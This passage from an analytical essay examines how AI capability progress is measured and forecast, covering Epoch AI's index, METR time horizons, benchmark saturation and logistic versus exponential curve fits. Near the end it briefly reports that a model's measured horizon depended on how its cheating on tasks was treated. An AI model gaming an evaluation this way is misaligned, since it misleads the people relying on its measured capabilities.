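But a correlation of 0.97 doesn't show whether progress is speeding up. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 correlate 0.97 with their own squares, even though the numbers rise in equal steps and the step from 99² to 100² is about 66 times as large as the step from 1² to 2². Two scales related in this way would correlate just as highly, though one would show steady progress and the other constant acceleration. The close match with ranks does support statements about which models are far apart and which are close together.

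Ranks would also be a poor measure of progress. If a developer released 100 small updates instead of one large one, the best rank would rise by 100 places instead of one, though the final model might be the same. The index largely avoids this problem because the number of releases doesn't determine the distances between models' scores.

A better defence of the logistic scale is that it has simple relationships with other quantities. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Capability also seems to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Such simple relationships make a scale convenient, and physicists settled on a temperature scale partly for this reason. The support is still thin, however. In the three families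 of Meta's Llama models that the paper examined, ten times the compute raised capability by between 0.28 and 0.46 units, so the relationship isn't the same everywhere. A curved scale would also predict the time horizon well if the conversion formula could curve too.

Many users were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step is larger on the fitted scale, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many good models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made GPT-5 seem like a smaller advance, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few of the tests in their data were run on it.

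### Tests for successive school years

Schools have a similar problem. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so anyone who wants to track children's progress over several years has to join different tests into one scale, a method called vertical scaling. Neighbouring year groups answer some of the same questions, and the shared questions link the tests.

Children can appear to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, depending on the method used to join the tests. Suppose pupils gain an average of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations in three successive years, with each gain measured against the spread of ability among pupils of that age. To put these gains on one scale, we need to know how the spread changes with age.

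| Assumed change in spread | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Widens by a third each year | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Widens by half each year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.35 |

The same pupils can appear to slow down, improve steadily or speed up, depending on the scale. The shared questions provide some evidence about the spread, but we can only interpret them through a model of how ability affects answers, and models differ. Lord's rescaling showed that very different scales can fit the same answers equally well.

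The subject matter also changes as pupils get older. If early tests are mostly arithmetic and later ones mostly algebra, a child's rise along the joined scale mixes progress in two skills. AI benchmarks have similarly shifted from general knowledge and common sense towards mathematics, programming and long tasks.

School testers usually have far better data for this than Epoch AI does. They may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils. The ECI joins 41 benchmarks, treats each one as a single question, and has results for only a minority of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. AI researchers do have one advantage, which is that they can give an old model a new test as long as the model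 is still available, while school testers can't go back and test earlier pupils at the same age.

### Tests chosen to separate current models

Benchmark makers want to tell the current best models apart, and Epoch AI prefers tests that aren't saturated. The index therefore depends on tests that people design and select in response to the models being measured. Scores might keep climbing at the same rate if progress slowed and new tests magnified small differences, or if progress sped up and new tests covered a wider range.

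The slope in the formula is meant to correct for this. A test that magnifies differences gets a steep slope, so a large rise in score counts as a small gain in capability. In the three-model example, C's score of 73 percent put it four units above B on a shallow test and one unit above B on a steep one. The correction works if the slope is accurate, but the slope is hardest to estimate when few older models score above the floor on the new test.

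Developers could also distort the index by training for its tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing 9 benchmarks whose results major developers had published with 10 whose results they hadn't, all from 2024 or later. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the published group. That is less than three months of progress at the average rate, and random divisions of the tests often produced a gap as large. This makes it less likely that developers' preferred tests explain much of the trend, but the comparison doesn't measure whether recent tests as a whole favour recent models.

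### Did progress speed up in 2024?

These objections matter most for the supposed acceleration of 2024. METR's time horizon seemed to start growing faster at about the same time, doubling every four months instead of every seven, and Ho and colleagues treat this as consistent with the acceleration they found. Epoch AI later estimated the horizon's acceleration at 40 percent, starting in October 2024. But the two measures don't confirm each other if both contain the same distortion.

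Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, most of them in mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps of reasoning. Their slopes in the fitted index are, on average, about 1.5 times those of older tests. Reasoning models are particularly good at this kind of work, so the index may have switched to tests that suit them just as they arrived.

The formula allows for steeper tests, so they don't create a false acceleration on their own. Suppose that models gain one unit a year in general knowledge and two in reasoning, and that old tests measure knowledge and new ones measure reasoning. Among models that took both kinds, scores would spread out twice as fast on the new tests. The fitted slope would be twice as large for the new tests, and progress on the index would remain steady.

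The acceleration could be misleading for two other reasons. First, the fit might underestimate how steep the new tests are. The penalty on extreme values pulls slopes together, and without it the newer tests come out about twice as steep as the older ones instead of 1.5 times. If the figure without the penalty is right, gaps measured with new tests are about a third too large, and an apparent acceleration of 1.95 times would really be about 1.5 times. Second, reasoning may have started to improve faster in 2024 while knowledge and other abilities didn't. Because the index has moved to tests of reasoning, it would show this as faster progress in general, when the acceleration was real but limited to reasoning.

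#### The seam in METR's tasks

METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks. About a quarter are very short software tasks, called Software Atomic Actions, and most of the rest are much longer tasks from HCAST. The share of tasks solved by the best models began to rise faster when it passed about 25 percent, which is roughly the point where they had solved the short tasks and were starting to solve the longer ones.

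The proposed explanation is that long tasks separate models more sharply, for the same reason that long chains of steps do under all-or-nothing scoring. A model improving at a constant rate would then climb slowly through the short tasks and quickly through the long ones. Some of METR's results fit this. Its curves predict too much success on short tasks, and using HCAST alone gives a steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon also falls, oddly, when its failures on short tasks are changed to successes, which would make sense if short and long tasks need curves of different steepness.

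How sharply individual tasks separate models probably can't explain the whole bend, though. If tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, a model's total rises at the same rate however sharp each task is, except near the ends of the suite. A less sharp task starts adding to the total earlier and stops later, but it adds the same amount overall. Uneven spacing matters more, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example.

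That distortion should have ended once the best models passed 30 minutes. From o3 (110 minutes, April 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026), the horizon still doubled at the faster pace, about every three and a half months. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was five hours, which would make the doubling time almost seven months, the same as before 2024. METR has too few long tasks to settle the question.

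#### Epoch AI's cross-checks

The most thorough comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models' results, mainly over the next six months. It repeated the analysis with records interpolated daily, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

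Progress accelerated on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML is unusual because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't been training them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. But WeirdML is also the only one of the four that uses a single unchanged test rather than joining older and newer material. Its different result is therefore also what we would expect if the joins caused the apparent change in pace on the other three.

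The mathematics index helps a little to separate the explanations. Of its main components, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is lower than those of the later tests, so the index still joins tests with different slopes. But the researchers fitted the index to individual questions and set the penalty loosely enough for most slopes to differ up to tenfold from the median. Underestimated slopes are therefore a less likely cause of the acceleration in this index, and models may have improved faster at mathematics in particular.

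In December 2024, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model without reasoning at the time, and six days later OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Epoch AI scores them at 135 and 143, and their intervals don't overlap. If the two models took similar tests, a gradual change in benchmarks can't explain the gap, because they were released less than a week apart. So the jump that came with reasoning models looks real, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

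The lasting change in speed is less certain, and reasoning may not be its only cause. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose from 126 (GPT-4) in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, about 3 points a year. It then rose to 138 by February 2025, about 11 points a year. Either ordinary models also began to improve faster, or the new tests made them appear to. The early rate is also uncertain, because GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130. If its true score was 121, the early rate was about 7 points a year, much closer to the later one.

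The evidence for faster progress in mathematics and programming is fairly good. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are harder to check automatically, since developers can train models most easily where a program can mark the answers. A more direct test would run many 2023 models on the newer benchmarks and current models on the older ones. That would give better estimates of the slopes and show whether the models' strengths had changed.

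### More than one ability

A single index works as well as it does because models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in January 2026 that scores are well correlated even across different subjects. But the correlation isn't perfect. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern, in which models are strong in programming but weak in vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because it is common among Claude models.

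Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160, and less well on other subjects. We can't tell from these scores whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at programming, because the method brings every subject to the same level.

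A more ambitious version, fitted in the summer of 2026, gives each model four abilities. The formula becomes

score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

where g is the guessing floor, the four θs are the model's abilities, the four a's are how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and d sets the difficulty. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The fit also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were additional models.

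The four abilities that emerge correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicts scores left out of the fit much better than using a single index. It also allows a better comparison between people and models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. With four abilities, the best models rank above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles, so the date when AI overtakes people is different for each ability.

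The extra detail requires extra assumptions. The data contains only 6 percent of the possible scores, and repeated runs of the same program at first found different sets of abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers added two rules. Experts must be at least as good as generalists at everything, and each new release in a family of models is expected, though not required, to improve on the one before. Even then, four of ten runs placed some of the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates by months or years.

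The ability behind the older question-answering tests also shows how weakly old and new benchmarks are connected. The eight tests that define it most clearly have no results for any model released after mid-2024, so current models' positions on it come almost entirely from the assumption that new releases improve. That assumption is reasonable for filling gaps in a profile, but it builds in some improvement where scores are missing, which makes this version less suitable for judging whether progress has slowed.

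## Fitting and extrapolating S-curves

People who fit an S-curve to benchmark scores usually want to know where it goes next. The standard four-parameter logistic curve gives the score at time t as

g + (c − g)/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where g is the floor, c is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when the score is halfway between the two) and k is the rate, which sets how steeply the curve climbs. Fitting software looks for the values that bring the curve closest to the recorded scores. Early scores give a fair idea of the rate but almost none of the ceiling.

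### Three early scores

Suppose the record score on a new test goes from 2 to 4 to 8 percent in three successive half-years, and the floor is zero. The first two columns of the table continue the series with logistic curves that pass through the first two scores, and the third continues it by doubling.

| Step | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
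| 3 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| 6 | 31 | 42 | 64 |
| 7 | 39 | 60 | 128 |

At step 3, the two logistic curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. On a 100-item test, a score of 8 percent has a standard error of 2.7 points, so we can't tell from the scores which ceiling is right. Four steps later, the curves predict 39 and 60 percent.

The growth equation explains why. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes logistic growth as

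dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where A is the quantity that grows and K is the height of the plateau. The first term alone would give exponential growth. Only the second contains K, and it is smaller than the first by a factor of A/K. At a score of 8 percent, it slows growth by 8 percent if the ceiling is 100 and by 16 percent if the ceiling is 50. The difference becomes easy to see only near the midpoint, when half of the rise is over.

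Even when we can see where scores rise fastest, we can infer the ceiling from that point only if we know the shape of the curve. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at about 37 percent of its ceiling. If growth is fastest at a score of 30 percent, a logistic curve will level off at 60 percent and a Gompertz curve at about 82 percent.

The ceiling for a benchmark percentage is usually known before fitting. It is 100, or somewhat less if some items have wrong answer keys or broken tests. That leaves only the midpoint and the rate to fit, and the resulting curve forecasts when scores will level off near the ceiling. A time horizon has no fixed maximum. Anyone who fits a four-hour ceiling to a series of time horizons is therefore claiming that AI models will stop improving at about that level, and a close fit isn't enough to support that claim.

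### Three curves for five benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a four-parameter logistic curve, a four-parameter Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record percentage scores on each of five benchmarks up to December 2025. HumanEval consists of short programming problems and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions. The table gives each curve's AIC (Akaike information criterion), which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. Lower is better, and a gap of less than about 2 means little.

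| Benchmark | Number of records | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Ceiling of the best curve (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | None (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | None (line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92 |

The two S-curves are never more than 1.3 points apart, so we can't tell from these scores whether the approach to the ceiling mirrors the rise from the floor. An S-curve clearly beats the line only on GPQA Diamond, and the line clearly wins only on MATH. The GPQA Diamond result is itself uncertain, because statisticians usually add a further penalty for parameters when samples are this small. That would remove at least 11 points of the logistic curve's 13-point lead. On MMLU, the same correction would put the line well ahead.

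The line can't keep fitting MATH scores for long, because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Across all the models with complete data, Krakauer found that MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year, a pace that would take any test from 0 to 100 percent in about three years. A curve can have a low AIC, meaning that it fits the recorded scores well for its number of parameters, and still be certain to fail soon afterwards.

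The fitted ceilings aren't reliable either. No model can score the 104 percent predicted for HumanEval. The 94 percent predicted for MMLU is possible, but the earlier fit by Gundlach and colleagues levelled off at 80 percent, and no model in their data had scored above that. The two fits used different horizontal axes, but both ceilings depended heavily on which models were in the data. Auditing the questions would be a better way to estimate the ceiling.

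### Forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) did fix the ceilings in advance. Its forecasts covered three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, the programming tasks described earlier; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering tasks.

Each forecast combined two fits. The first was a straight line fitted to the leading models' Elo ratings by release date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The second was a logistic curve relating Elo to the benchmark score, fitted to all the tested models. Elo has no ceiling, so the straight line can continue after benchmark scores level off near the maximum. However, a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

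They had chosen this method after testing six on 38 older models, repeatedly fitting each method to the earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The chosen method's typical error for record scores was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a logistic curve fitted directly to release dates. A method that used a summary of other benchmark scores instead of Elo had an error of only 8.2 points, but the necessary scores weren't available for all the leading models.

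| Benchmark | Assumed ceiling | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setups | Target and expected date | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 54% | 87% | 90%, March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 100% | 55% | 66% | 90%, December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 1.67 | 0.73 | None | 1.0, December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

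The target dates for the first two tests assume the best setups, where a setup is the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and the ceiling of 1.67 is an average of the test-makers' guesses at the best achievable results.

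The record on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was no higher than 80.9 percent, at least 6 points below the forecast for the best setups. The forecast curve would have passed 81 percent only about three months earlier, since it takes about two months to rise from 87 to 90 percent and is steeper at lower scores. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

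But the assumed ceiling was probably wrong. OpenAI's audit, published a year after the forecast, implies that a model could score at most about 84 percent by writing correct code alone. A score of 80.9 percent would then be 96 percent of the achievable maximum, so by this measure progress was faster than the forecast, unless models had memorised many of the solutions. Any model that reaches 90 percent must pass some of the tasks that OpenAI judged seriously flawed, so reaching that score on schedule would be weak evidence that the forecast was right about programming ability.

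The forecast of 54 percent applies only to the simple setup, which stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens, so records set with better tools can't test it. The same is true of the RE-Bench forecast, because it used scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best out of the models. A fair test of these forecasts would require running the models of January 2026 with the old software.

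Later scores on SWE-bench show a test close to saturation. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the top five models on SWE-bench scored within 1.3 points of each other, while their scores on GPQA, the science test, differed by up to 9.1 points. On 500 tasks, the standard error of a score near 80 percent is about 1.8 points, so the order of those five models could easily be due to chance. Some of the contrast arises because the paper chose the models by their SWE-bench scores, and the five best scores on any test tend to be close together.

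### A ceiling for time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic S-curve with an adjustable ceiling to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025. If it is right, the time horizon has grown by fewer minutes each month since then.

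The paper plots the ceiling without stating its value, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. The fitted curve is steepest in June 2025, between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about two hours, so the horizon should level off at about four hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for the slowdown. In their second model, a horizon h is the product of two abilities,

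h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b is the ability of the basic language model, r is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without such training, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. The fit puts the midpoint for basic ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, basic ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total climbing, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough follows.

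A product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints provably grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Early on, every factor is growing, so their growth rates add up. Each time a factor flattens, the product grows more slowly. In this simplified version, the doubling time should get longer with each midpoint, but in METR's data it seems to have become shorter after 2024. The fitted model can fit a period of faster growth because it switches reasoning on only for some AI models.

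The table gives the errors they report, with the square roots added to show the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Two abilities, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two abilities, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two abilities, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The comparison favours the single logistic curve, whose error is far smaller than METR's, because its parameters were chosen to minimise squared error in minutes. METR instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. In squared minutes, predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the total, while predicting 160 minutes for a model with a 140-minute horizon adds 400, though it is proportionally much closer.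 The single logistic curve therefore mainly describes the eight models released from September 2024 onwards, which is little data for estimating three parameters.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons for a similar reason. It sees no sign that the exponential growth is slowing, and when data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

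Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, their models have more parameters than METR's, and nobody has verified that the two abilities multiply. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The fits support that more modest claim, since both shapes describe the horizons up to late 2025 reasonably well.

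### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The lower ends of the intervals, 5 and 8.5 hours, are both above 4 hours, so the single logistic curve seems to be wrong.

But METR had changed its task suite in between. Ge and colleagues used horizons from the first version, which had 170 tasks, and the new estimates come from the second, which has 228. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models measured on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between models were 1.206 times as large on the second version (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). Two models whose horizons differed tenfold on the first version would differ about 16-fold on the second. The revision alone would shorten a doubling time of seven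 months to less than six.

We can use this to convert the four-hour ceiling to the new version. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the old version and, according to Lee, about three hours on the new one. Scaling up from there by Costa's figure raises the ceiling to about six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes six hours, so that result doesn't refute the curve after all, but six hours is outside the interval for Mythos Preview. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which makes a true horizon as low as six hours unlikely for Mythos Preview. So the single logistic curve has probably failed.

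The model with two abilities is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and both Claude models came out before then. It puts reasoning at its midpoint in June 2026, so the final horizon should be at most about double that summer's level. If horizons doubled every seven months after GPT-5, the summer level would be six or seven hours and the plateau about 13 hours on the old version of the suite. On the new version, the plateau could easily be above 16 hours, where METR can no longer measure it well.

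METR's estimates after the spring of 2026 don't settle which curve fits better. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, had a horizon of 11.3 hours by METR's standard method. That is shorter than Mythos Preview's, but it is weak evidence of a plateau because METR (2026) found that the figure depends heavily on how it treats the model's cheating. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities, which counts against a plateau in 2026, though the update also changed the tasks. Costa argues that any dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system, so a fair comparison of the two curves would require testing old and new models on the same set of long tasks.

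### Evidence for a real plateau

A flat line on a single benchmark can come from the test's ceiling, a gap in the difficulty of its items, or a lack of tests on newer models. To rule these out, we would want to see record scores slow on several tests at once, all well below verified ceilings. For example, if an audit finds that 95 of a test's 100 items are solvable, and the best models stay near 60 percent for a year, the ceiling didn't cause the plateau. The tests should also cover different subjects, and the newest models should take them under the same conditions as the older ones.

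Measures without a ceiling should slow as well. For time horizons, that means the doubling time lengthens over several successive models, on a suite with many tasks that the best model can't yet do. A smaller gain in one release could be noise. Nguyen and Fithian consider it possible that difficulty rises more steeply with human time on tasks longer than today's. Horizons would then grow more slowly even with steady gains in ability, so it would be worth checking whether the ability estimates slow too.

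This kind of evidence takes time to collect. On Epoch AI's index, the leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, and a new leader's score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If that rate suddenly halved, the best model would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months. After a year the gap would be 7 points, which is much harder to attribute to error in one model's score.

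A confirmed slowdown might only reflect slower growth in spending on compute, and end when spending picked up again. If the technology were reaching a limit, the same increase in resources would produce smaller gains. Even then, the limit might apply only to one way of building models. For example, scores on contest mathematics stayed low for more than a year until reasoning models arrived.

Evidence from late 2026 mostly suggests that capabilities have not plateaued, at least on tasks that a program can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and saw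 no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Thezvi adds that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal work. Task length has no ceiling, so a ceiling can't explain why growth fell behind METR's trend. But growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing down, and the four months he examined are too short a period to show whether it was slowing.
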